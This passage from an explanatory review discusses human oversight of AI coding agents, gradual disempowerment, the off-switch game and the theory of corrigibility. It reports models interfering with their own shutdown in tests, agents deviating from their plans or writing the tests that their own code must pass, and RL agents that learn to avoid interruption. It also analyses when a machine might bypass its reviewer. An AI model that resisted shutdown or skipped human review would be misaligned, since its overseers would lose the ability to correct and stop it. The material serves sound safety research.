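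They coped by taking shortcuts. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it, although agents sometimes deviate from their plans. Others accepted code that passed its tests, but tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and sometimes the agent had written the tests itself. Many skimmed the agent's summary of its own work. When the work was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent outright. One developer who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier released a feature written in it after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit".

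Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. A developer who has to approve thousands of lines a week may have no better option. One participant, however, still read every line of serious work because colleagues rely on the author to know how the code behaves.

Seventeen interviews can show that such shortcuts exist, but not how common they are or how many faults they let through. Twelve of the participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The tasks were also small, which may be why hardly anyone watched an agent work. Agents now take on much longer tasks, for which a quick look at the result is a weaker check.

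### Does overseeing AI wear out the overseer?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". As an automated system does more, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what the system is doing. The operator still has to take over when the system fails, but is less prepared to do so.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and argue that overseeing them degrades the abilities that oversight needs. An agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps stopping to ask for permission. After enough requests, users approve them without paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is evidence that it is wrong. European law expects the overseers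 of high-risk systems to guard against this bias. The agent also does the work that used to keep the overseer in practice.

Companies often train and evaluate AI systems on users' reactions, including their approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries that make faults harder to spot. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop but have not shown that it occurs.

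They collected no data of their own. Their evidence on coding agents comes largely from users' own accounts and from interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, a study that Passi also co-wrote, so the two papers are not independent confirmation of each other. They draw on other fields for evidence of skill loss. One study they cite recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model, but this does not show that programmers become worse at finding bugs.

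A closer experiment, by Shen and Tamkin (2026), appears in the paper by Bodkin and colleagues. It randomly assigned developers to learn a new programming library with or without AI. The AI users were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, and on average they were not significantly faster. This is good evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill. It is relevant to beginners and to the developer who was new to Go, though a firm that hires fewer young developers will train fewer reviewers anyway. The experiment does not show that experts lose a skill they already have, and none of these studies followed experienced reviewers for years to see whether they found fewer faults.

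The records that He and colleagues studied fit a simpler explanation, lack of time. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three requests a month before and after the surge, while silent approvals roughly doubled. People who had lost the ability to review would probably have commented less. These reviewers seem to have done as many careful reviews as before and approved the rest without comment. More reviewers or fewer changes would help with a shortage of time, but reviewers who had lost the skill would first need practice.

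Skill may still fade over a longer period. Some people expect users to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users of a search engine judge its results, whereas users of an agent have to authorise actions in the middle of a plan, and that agents are changing too quickly for habits to settle. These differences will make adapting harder, but they don't show that people can't do it. Lost skill matters less if AI makes fewer mistakes, but Bainbridge's irony applies most strongly to a system that rarely fails, because its operator almost never gets to practise.

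### Remedies that keep a person in the review

To reduce approval fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues suggest fewer, better-placed approvals. The agent would work freely within fixed limits, ask only before consequential steps and group related changes for review. They draw on research into fatigue, including among clinicians who receive repeated software alerts, but cite no trial in which fewer requests led code reviewers to catch more faults. Someone also has to decide in advance which steps are consequential, and could miss a dangerous one.

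Asking people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's has better support. In a 2021 experiment on AI-assisted decisions, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that measures like this, which make people think before accepting an answer, reduced overreliance on AI, though people tend to dislike them. A code reviewer could write down how a change might fail before opening the AI's summary. But the experiment did not involve code review, and this step would take time that reviewers already lack.

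Regular practice without AI could plausibly help code reviewers keep their skills, and other professions have long relied on drills, but the case for it in code review is mostly inferred from evidence on skill loss. Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter measure for AI companies, in which independent auditors would pick a piece of work and have the people responsible explain it without AI help, much as in a thesis defence. If they failed, the company would have to hold back every system that depended on the work until they understood it.

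The number of audits needed is modest if poor understanding is common. When a share $p$ of the work would fail, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one failure is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. The proposal's main experimental support is a 1996 study by Mosier and others, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. It is therefore reasonable to expect that the prospect of an audit would improve review, though this is untested at an AI company. The audits would also slow development, which is intentional.

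None of these remedies measures whether reviewers still catch faults. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many the reviewers find, which would measure $m$ directly, unlike the revert rate. They acknowledge that this is also a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse in performance reviews, and that reviewers may learn to look for planted errors instead of real ones. Even so, a modest number of planted errors would have revealed more about review at the company with the productivity target than two years of revert rates did.

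### AI that reviews AI

The remaining option is to let AI do the reviewing. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,000 past changes from open-source projects and 800 from one large company's private code, all of which had introduced bugs that people later confirmed. The AI reviewers were not told whether a change contained a bug, and a review counted as a success if the bug was among its five most serious findings.

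The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9 percent of the bugs in the open-source changes. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7 percent. The best reviewer found 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2 percent of those that people discovered only afterwards. The second figure matters more because it suggests that an AI reviewer can find many bugs that human reviewers miss.

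Anthropic reports a lower figure for its own code, estimating that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This may be partly because its code is private. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, AI reviewers also did much worse on private projects, where a reviewer more often needs to know how the rest of the system works. They were also weaker on large, mixed changes and seldom ran the code they were judging.

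These tests measure how many known bugs the AI finds, but they do not count false alarms or include bugs that nobody has discovered. It is also uncertain whether AI comments make human reviewers better. In a controlled study that Yang and colleagues cite, expert developers who received AI-generated reviews found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and they saved no time.

An AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the AI whose code it checks. If two checks each miss 30 percent of faults and their misses are unrelated, only 9 percent get past both, but if they miss the same faults, 30 percent get through and the second check adds nothing. A model that misunderstood the requirements when it wrote the code could easily misunderstand them again when it reviews the code. The developers who felt safer when two agents agreed were assuming that the agents make different mistakes.

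Yang and colleagues did not test this. The code changes they studied date from 2015 to 2026, so many predate AI agents that write whole pull requests. But two details make the worry credible. Some AI reviewers relied on misleading descriptions of a change, and when an AI writes both the code and its description, the same misunderstanding can appear in both. The researchers also used models from three different companies to score the reviews, because a model may favour the output of its own family. A software company could take a similar precaution by having a model from one AI company review code written by a model from another, although models trained on similar material may still share some blind spots.

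The question already matters at the company that doubled its output. About 32 percent of its pull requests ended up with no human review, and only about 10 percent lacked the AI label, so at least 22 percent were AI-written changes that no person had reviewed. The company could test whether shared faults get through by planting errors typical of the model that writes its code, then comparing how many that model and a competitor's model catch.

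## The argument that losing jobs leads to losing control

At the company that doubled its output, reviewers kept their jobs while a growing share of the code went into use without human review. Some people argue that the greater danger begins when people lose their jobs, because institutions listen to people whose work they need. If they are right, job loss and loss of control are two stages of one process, and treating them separately is a mistake.

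The fullest version of this view is *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors released in January 2025. They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. This would happen through ordinary decisions to give a task to a machine that can do it better or more cheaply than a person. Influence here is broader than intervention, because it includes a say over the laws, budgets and companies that determine whether anyone may stop an AI system.

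### The argument step by step

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, distinguishes two ways people keep large institutions working in their interest. Explicit control includes voting and choosing what to buy. Implicit control comes from institutions' need for people to run them. For example, a government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its taxpayers healthy and educated. It also needs officials to carry out its orders and soldiers who won't refuse them. A later post by a co-author, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, treats implicit control as the more important of the two.

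AI could weaken both kinds. In the economy, people without wages have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what those people want. Companies also have less reason to train people, and a company that has a person check every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. In culture, ideas have so far needed living people to spread them, so a culture that ruined its own members tended to die out. That limit loosens once AI produces much of what people read and watch. A state that taxes AI companies and uses AI officials and security forces could ignore its citizens with less harm to itself.

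The losses then reinforce each other. A company that grows rich from AI can lobby for weaker rules that make it even richer, while AI-made media persuade voters that handing over more decisions is progress. People can no longer use the state to fix the economy, or public opinion to fix the state, because they have lost influence over all three.

The conclusion also requires that people can't recover, which dependence on machines alone doesn't establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it.

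These steps have very different amounts of support:

| Step | Support in the paper |
|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Argued, partly from states that live on oil |
| AI becomes able to do nearly all useful work better or more cheaply | Mostly assumed |
| Votes and other formal powers weaken once institutions no longer need people | Argued by analogy, without a direct precedent |
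| Losses in one domain speed up losses in the others | Argued through plausible mechanisms, without measurements |
| People fail to reverse the process in time | Largely assumed |

The argument applies only when its assumption about AI's abilities holds. METR's recent tests suggest that AI is weaker at judgement than at coding, and as long as that is true, employers and governments will still need many people.

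Other researchers have adopted the argument that job loss leads to loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart in which AI displaces workers, who then lose their autonomy and can no longer afford basic necessities. But the flowchart is based on a gradual disempowerment scenario, so it restates the argument and is not independent evidence for it.

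### What oil states show

Some governments already need little of their citizens' labour because they live on income from a resource such as oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples, and argues that such states lose the incentive to look after their people. Governments that drew most of their revenue from AI would be in a similar position. The paper proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, to be passed before governments lose the incentive to do so. Such a tax could replace lost wages, but it would not restore citizens' leverage, because the state would still live on AI revenue.

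Researchers disagree about how much oil weakens democracy. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, and not only in the Middle East. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing dependence on resources did not make them more authoritarian. Their method deals better with the possibility that many oil states would have been authoritarian anyway. The evidence from oil states therefore supports the argument less firmly than its supporters tend to suggest.

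The Gulf monarchies are also a problem for the first premise. They depend heavily on foreign workers, who cannot vote and whom the state can deport. An economy can depend on people's labour without those people having any political control. Labour seems to give people power only where they can also organise, strike or vote.

Norwegians and retired people are both imperfect examples of people who kept political control without economic leverage. Norway's government earns a great deal from oil and has stayed democratic, but the country was a democracy before it found the oil, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes. Retired people are a closer match, since most of them supply no labour and many live on public pensions, yet politicians compete for their votes. However, most other people in their societies work and expect to retire one day, so pensioners may be benefiting from the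 leverage of workers.

None of these cases tests the argument directly, because each state still needed some people's labour. No state has yet been able to do without human labour, so the argument is as hard to confirm as it is to refute. The cases do suggest that it matters which institutions exist before people lose their leverage.

### Would everyone lose control, or only most people?

The most detailed criticism comes from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that its author calls very rough. The author accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that the income would still go to somebody, by default the humans who own the machines. Those owners could have AI invest it for them, and governments could tax whatever the AI systems earned. This would concentrate wealth heavily, but humans would still hold it.

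The notes make the same objection about the state. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies, and they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose power. The author sees no convincing reason they would let that happen unless the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its owners don't share. The author guesses that all humans losing power to well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The notes also suggest that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with AI's help.

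In the discussion that followed, the paper's authors replied that much depends on whose wishes the AI follows. A tax authority's AI may serve the tax authority but not the minister in charge of it. They added that investments are only as safe as the state that enforces property rights. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments can't. Leaders might also knowingly accept a bad bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for life and AI takes over afterwards, because those who refused would lose ground to those who accepted.

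One example given for this argument is Britain, where officials still collect taxes in the name of a king who has little say in how the government spends them. The example shows that a formal title can outlast the power it once carried, but not that rulers lose power without noticing. English kings fought to keep theirs. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and James II fled the country.

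On balance, the critic seems right that the paper does not explain well enough how the last powerful humans would lose their position. But this is only partly reassuring, because if a few dozen people kept the authority to stop AI systems, humanity could still intervene while nearly everyone had lost any part in it. An unemployed clerk whose benefits an AI system had cut off would depend on the goodwill of the system's owners.

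In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, disputes the assumption that people would let job loss lead to a loss of control. He argues that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. New technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded protective rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge because, for example, the European Union has stronger employment protection than the United States. People everywhere would permanently lose influence only if all such differences stopped mattering.

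If Jedlička is right, job loss could lead to more intervention, because people who have lost their work to AI have a strong motive to demand limits on it. He thinks today's displaced workers, many of them highly skilled, may also be better able to organise than the Luddites were. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI.

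Resistance also depends partly on leverage that AI threatens. A strike by screenwriters hurts a studio that needs scripts, but it would do little harm to one that could get them from a machine. Votes and demonstrations don't depend on labour in the same way, though *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes that AI-equipped security forces could contain a revolt. People who want legal limits on AI therefore have a reason to seek them early, while they can still withhold something that employers and governments need.

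*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, expresses more confidence that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Unemployment does not remove those rights. But Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to have less effect on what governments do, and that could happen even if people keep the legal right to vote.

### Who will learn to judge AI's work?

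Job loss could also weaken control by reducing expertise. People usually learn to recognise bad work in their field by doing simpler tasks under someone more experienced. If AI takes over those tasks, fewer people may acquire the judgement that oversight requires, even if no experienced worker loses a job or a skill.

There are early signs of job loss among young workers. In an August 2026 update to their "Canaries" study, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", and its finding about young workers doesn't show a general collapse in employment.

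A rival explanation is remote work. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are desk jobs that people can do from home, and beginners are harder to train at a distance. Employers may have turned to experienced staff for that reason, and would have done so even without AI. Looking at exposed jobs that people have to do on site could help separate the two explanations. If young workers are falling behind there too, remote work can't be the whole cause.

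Beginners whom nobody hires don't get the training they would need to become overseers, whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If remote work is to blame, bringing trainees back to the office might be enough. If AI does beginners' tasks more cheaply, somebody has to fund training that no longer pays for itself. A single company has little reason to do so, because the people it trains can leave for a competitor.

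Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, explain why automation can make some jobs require more expertise and others less. They compare two occupations that looked doomed 40 years ago. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic but left them the difficult reconciliations. Their wages rose by 39 percent, and their employment fell by 32 percent because fewer people could do the remaining work. Software and scanners took over inventory clerks' difficult tracking and pricing, which left them mainly counting and stocking. Their wages fell by 13 percent, and their employment grew by 175 percent.

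The same pattern appeared across 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. Where the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18 percent. This historical pattern can't show which tasks AI will take from any particular job, and Autor and Thompson call the future highly uncertain.

The framework implies two possible outcomes for oversight. If AI takes over the routine checks and leaves the hard judgements to people, overseers will be fewer, better paid and more skilled, like the accounting clerks. If it takes over the judgements and leaves people to press "approve", overseers will resemble the inventory clerks. Many people could then hold oversight jobs while providing very little oversight, like the clerk who has no real means of refusing a decision.

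Autor and Thompson also note that a task can be easy in one job and require expertise in another. Basic coding is simple for a senior engineer but is a junior developer's main skill. An AI tool that writes basic code frees the senior engineer for harder work but takes away the work the junior would have learned from. Both effects can raise this year's output, and the missing training becomes a problem only when the senior engineer retires.

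A simple calculation suggests how long that might take. Suppose people train for 10 years and then work as qualified overseers for 30, with equal numbers entering each year. If the number of entrants falls by 19 percent and stays there, the pool of qualified overseers after $t$ years, for $t$ between 10 and 40, is smaller by

$$19\% \times \frac{t-10}{30}.$$

The pool does not shrink for the first 10 years. It is about 6 percent smaller after 20 years, and the full 19 percent smaller only after 40. The "Canaries" figure measures a gap in employment rather than a permanent fall in recruitment, so this calculation only illustrates the time scale. At the company that doubled its output, pull requests per reviewer doubled in little more than a year. In the near term, the growing amount of work to check threatens oversight much more than a shortage of new recruits does.

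The shortage could become serious sooner in a field that stopped hiring beginners altogether. Such a field would lose a third of its qualified overseers in 20 years. New kinds of expertise may replace the old, and Autor and Thompson reject the idea that the amount of expertise to learn is fixed. But they warn that new expertise usually benefits different people from those who lost the old kind, and may not arrive quickly enough. If machines made human expertise worthless, they think the central challenge would be to keep democracy stable without a labour market that spreads income widely. This concern is close to that of Kulveit and colleagues.

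### Control as a source of jobs

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict almost the opposite, that a growing share of human work will consist of directing and controlling AI. When machines took over physical labour, people moved into operating and supervising them, and something similar may happen with mental work. Automation would then create oversight jobs, and companies would have a commercial reason to pay for them because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes.

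Narayanan defended the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. He divides the effects of AI into better models, products built on them, early adoption and, last, the reorganisation of work. The last stage takes decades. When factories switched to electricity, owners who simply replaced their steam engines with electric ones gained little, and factories laid out around electric power took 40 years to develop. Narayanan claims that even software engineering has hardly begun this reorganisation. He makes an exception for a future discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

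A transition lasting decades would leave time to train people and pass laws, which weakens the case that disempowerment is inevitable. A slow transition is less reassuring about oversight, because companies adopt AI tools before they reorganise, and the reorganisation may come years later.

The prediction also depends on what the new jobs involve. Unger and Narayanan criticise the usual form of "human in the loop", in which a person gives an agent a task, goes away and checks the result at the end. They report that many programmers who now supervise coding agents complain of overload and burnout. They prefer an agent that shows its sources, assumptions and intermediate steps, so that a person can steer it while it works. This would address the problem of the approving clerk, but they present it as a research programme, and employers can't yet rely on it.

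Whether companies will pay for such work is also uncertain. They have more reason to pay for control that prevents their own losses than for control that prevents losses to customers or strangers. Laws that require competent human oversight could partly make up for this, but that again depends on governments remaining responsive to the public. Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right that control will employ many people, even if much of the work protects only the companies that employ them.

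### Why the effects are slow

When people lose political influence along with their jobs, the effect on intervention comes mainly through laws and institutions. They might fail to win a law that authorises a regulator to stop a system, or the regulator might lose its funding. The loss of expertise slows people in detecting and judging faults, because fewer of them can recognise one. Both processes take years, and even a complete loss of political influence wouldn't by itself prevent an operator from immediately revoking an agent's credentials.

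A working off switch doesn't refute the argument either. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) considers how people could lose influence even if they can still shut the systems down. Suppose a hospital's AI system schedules every operation and nobody on the staff remembers how to do it by hand. The managers can switch the system off at any time, but they will tolerate a lot of bad scheduling before they do.

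In a LessWrong discussion, *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one commenter suggests that corrigible AI, which does not resist correction by the people responsible for it, would address the disempowerment problem fairly directly. Another points out that the paper's authors disagree. Corrigibility would help the hospital's managers correct their system, but it would not train staff to run the hospital without it or give patients a say in how the managers use it. Governments therefore have reason to protect training and political rights over the coming decades. To find out whether they can stop the system this week, the managers have to test the shutdown.

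## The off-switch game and the reasons a machine has to accept correction

A successful shutdown test shows the hospital's managers that the switch works today, but it may not work next month if the scheduling system can alter the software that the switch depends on. Once a system can affect its own off switch, people's ability to stop it depends partly on what the system is trying to do.

MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, doesn't pose this problem because it doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't stop them if it did, as Thornley (2024) points out in *The shutdown problem*. But an agent that can browse the web and run code may work out that a shutdown would leave its task unfinished. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to keep running because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A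 machine has the same reason under most other goals, so the problem can arise even if nobody programs in a wish to survive. Words such as "want" and "prefer" are shorthand here for how a system reliably acts.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) summarises the conditions for corrigibility that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. A corrigible system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. The last condition matters most for fast-improving systems, because a model could accept correction itself and still help build a successor that doesn't. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes a system's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which is complete only when any subagents have stopped too.

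Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon note in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that some leading models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. Thorstad considers this weak evidence about catastrophes. The most comprehensive study covered a single task with no significant harm at stake, and Google DeepMind researchers later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by giving clearer instructions. Thorstad is probably right about catastrophes, but an operator in an emergency would not want the shutdown to depend on careful wording.

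### The players and the payoffs

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would have its own reason not to disable its off switch. Their game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot's only aim is to do what is good for the human, but it is unsure whether she would like its plan. She can't write down everything she cares about, but she can judge the plan when she sees it.

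The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or propose the plan and defer to the human. If $U$ is the plan's value to the human, which may be negative, the payoffs are:

| Robot's choice | Human would allow the plan | Human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | $U$ | 0 |

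Both players receive the same payoff, because the robot cares only about the human's interests. Suppose she is rational, meaning that she allows the plan if it is good for her and presses the switch if it is bad. Deferring then gives the robot the benefit of every good plan and avoids the loss from every bad one, so it is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks the plan could turn out either way, deferring is strictly better, by

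$$\Delta = \min\{E[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\; E[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\}.$$

$\Delta$ is the smaller of the expected gain from the plan being good and the expected loss from its being bad. When acting looks better than switching off, $\Delta$ equals the expected loss that the human can prevent. Her decision gives the robot information about the plan, and free information can't make a decision-maker worse off on average.

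The result holds only if the human's choice depends on the plan. If the switch went off at random, deferring would never beat the better of the other two options. The robot must also be unsure of the plan's value, because otherwise it has no reason to defer to someone who might get it wrong. Benavoli and colleagues prove a related result for machines that learn people's preferences from their choices. If people make mistakes, such a machine will stay under supervision only if it keeps track of its own uncertainty instead of settling on one best estimate.

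The game also assumes that the robot is already trying to satisfy the human, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls giving a robot that aim a difficult open problem. A robot with some other aim would learn nothing useful from her objection.

### When the machine errs less often than its reviewer

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, and does not come from the paper. A plan is worth +10 with probability $p$, which is at least one half, and −10 otherwise. The human judges it wrongly with probability $e$, whether it is good or bad. Acting at once yields an average of

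$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10.$$

If the robot defers, it gains 10 when the plan is good and she allows it, and loses 10 when the plan is bad and she allows it by mistake:

$$10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e = 10p - 10e.$$

Deferring is therefore better than acting only when $e < 1-p$, meaning the human's judgements fail less often than the machine's plans. If the machine switches itself off, the payoff is zero, which is never better than acting when $p$ is at least one half.

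| | $p = 0.6$ | $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 9 |
| Defer to a reviewer who never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Defer to a reviewer who errs 10% of the time | 5 | 8.5 |
| Deferring pays if the reviewer errs less than | 40% | 5% |
| The same, if the delay costs 1 | 30% | never pays |

A reviewer who is wrong one time in ten adds a lot of value with the weaker machine, but she blocks more of the stronger machine's good plans than its bad ones, which removes its incentive to defer. If waiting for an answer also lowers the payoff by 1, even a perfect reviewer isn't worth consulting at $p = 0.95$, because she can save only 0.5 on average. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, note that earlier research had shown that the main results of the original game hold only if getting human feedback doesn't lower the payoff.

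The incentive to defer can disappear without anyone losing a job, because the machine's failure rate can fall below the reviewer's while her post, skill and pay stay the same. Adding reviewers might help, which is one way employing people can support control. If three reviewers each err independently 10 percent of the time and decide by majority, their decision is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. At $p = 0.95$, deferring to them yields 9.22, which is 0.22 more than acting. That advantage disappears if convening them reduces the payoff by more than that, or if they tend to make the same mistakes.

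A machine that stops deferring at this point is working correctly by the standards of the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch. The danger is that the machine acts on its own estimate of $p$, which may be wrong. Suppose the machine estimates 0.95 when the truth is 0.6, and its reviewer errs 10 percent of the time. The machine skips the review because it expects to earn 9 instead of 8.5, but on average it will earn 2 instead of 5. Outsiders may have no way to check the machine's estimate, and employers often don't know the reviewer's error rate, $e$, either. The software company that doubled its output had no record of how many faults its reviewers missed.

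The 5 percent limit holds only when success and failure have equal stakes. If a failed plan lost 100 instead of 10, deferring at $p = 0.95$ would be better than acting as long as the reviewer erred less than about 34 percent of the time. In the version by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the reviewer's errors also do less harm, because they occur mostly when little depends on the answer. So a capable machine could still have good reason to defer on dangerous plans, provided it recognises them as dangerous.

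Designers might try to preserve deference by making the machine less sure of itself, but this can make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but, past that point, reduced the value of its work, especially when it had many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a machine so uncertain that it defers too often to be of much use. Frequent requests for approval could also raise $e$, since tired reviewers approve what they haven't read.

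The game has only one round, and the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from her decision. If it could learn about them in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the human knows at least as much about the plan as the robot does. Garber and colleagues drop that assumption and find that even a robot that shares the human's aims may sometimes do best by bypassing a perfectly rational human.

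In their example, a user asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The assistant obtains a piece of code that works on just one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it yields zero:

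| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. A user on version 1.0 should then refuse, because a crash would do more harm than a success would do good, and a user on version 2.0 should agree, for an average payoff of 1. The assistant and user do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0. This policy occasionally causes a small loss, but it means users on version 1.0 can get their files deleted.

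The assistant could solve this problem with one message telling the user which code it had. The user could then make every decision correctly, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the machine can always defer if the human knows everything the machine knows, or if the machine can tell the human all of it. However, a machine that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer.

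Between these extremes, giving the human more information, or allowing a limited amount of communication, sometimes means that the machine defers less under the best strategy. The human and the machine together never do worse with more information, but human oversight can decrease. For agents that report to their users in short summaries, a better summary may therefore improve the outcome without giving the agent more reason to wait for approval.

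### Learning to avoid interruptions

Machines can also become biased against the off switch without reasoning about it. In reinforcement learning, training scores a model's attempts and strengthens the behaviour that scores better. If an interruption lowers the score, training may strengthen behaviour that avoids interruptions. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) treats this as part of the corrigibility problem.

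Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 1 for carrying a box in from outside, its more important job, and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. But half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. The robot learns to stay indoors, because the person's attempts to protect it from the rain have taught it to neglect its main task.

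Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop it from eventually learning to act as if it would never be interrupted again. Q-learning, a standard RL method, has this property because it values an action by assuming that the best available action will follow, so it ignores the moves an operator forces on it. Sarsa, a similar method, learns from the action that does follow, even a forced one, so interruptions bias what it learns. A small change fixes this by making Sarsa learn from the action it would have chosen itself.

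The proofs assume that the designers have specified the task's rewards correctly and that the learner tries every action in every situation over and over. They also require a stop command that sometimes fails, which is a drawback in a safety device. The failures let the learner keep exploring despite interruptions, and the command becomes fully reliable only in the limit. Orseau and Armstrong extended their result to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment, although no real computer could run this agent.

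They left open whether the result holds for policy-search methods, which adjust a model's behaviour directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy gradient, one such method, as not safely interruptible in its standard form, though a simple modification sometimes helps. After language models learn to predict text, AI companies often train them further with RL methods descended from policy gradient. The reassuring result for Q-learning therefore doesn't automatically carry over to this later stage.

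Orseau and Armstrong think planned interruptions may require a completely different solution. If the warehouse closes the robot down at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should take that into account and finish or secure its work beforehand.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley considers a trained agent that understands it has a shutdown button and can influence whether anyone presses it. He wants the agent to shut down when someone presses the button, to neither prevent nor cause the press, and to do its job competently. Each of his theorems shows that some ordinary-looking assumptions rule out such an agent or make it unlikely.

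| Theorem | Assumptions about the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | Its preferences are transitive and don't depend on what else is on offer. It thinks one step ahead and favours better chances of what it prefers. Shifting probability between outcomes it ranks equally makes no difference to it. It cares about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering | If it prefers the button unpressed, it tries to prevent the press. If it prefers the button pressed, it tries to cause the press |
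| Second | Its preferences are transitive, don't depend on what else is on offer, and are complete, so that it can rank any two options or regard them as exactly equal | If it has many preferences between runs of the same length, it also has many between long and short runs |
| Third | The assumptions of the second theorem hold. Only its results at each step and the time of shutdown matter to it, and it sometimes gives up a little now for more later | In some cases it accepts worse results now to influence the button later, and greater patience makes it willing to give up more |

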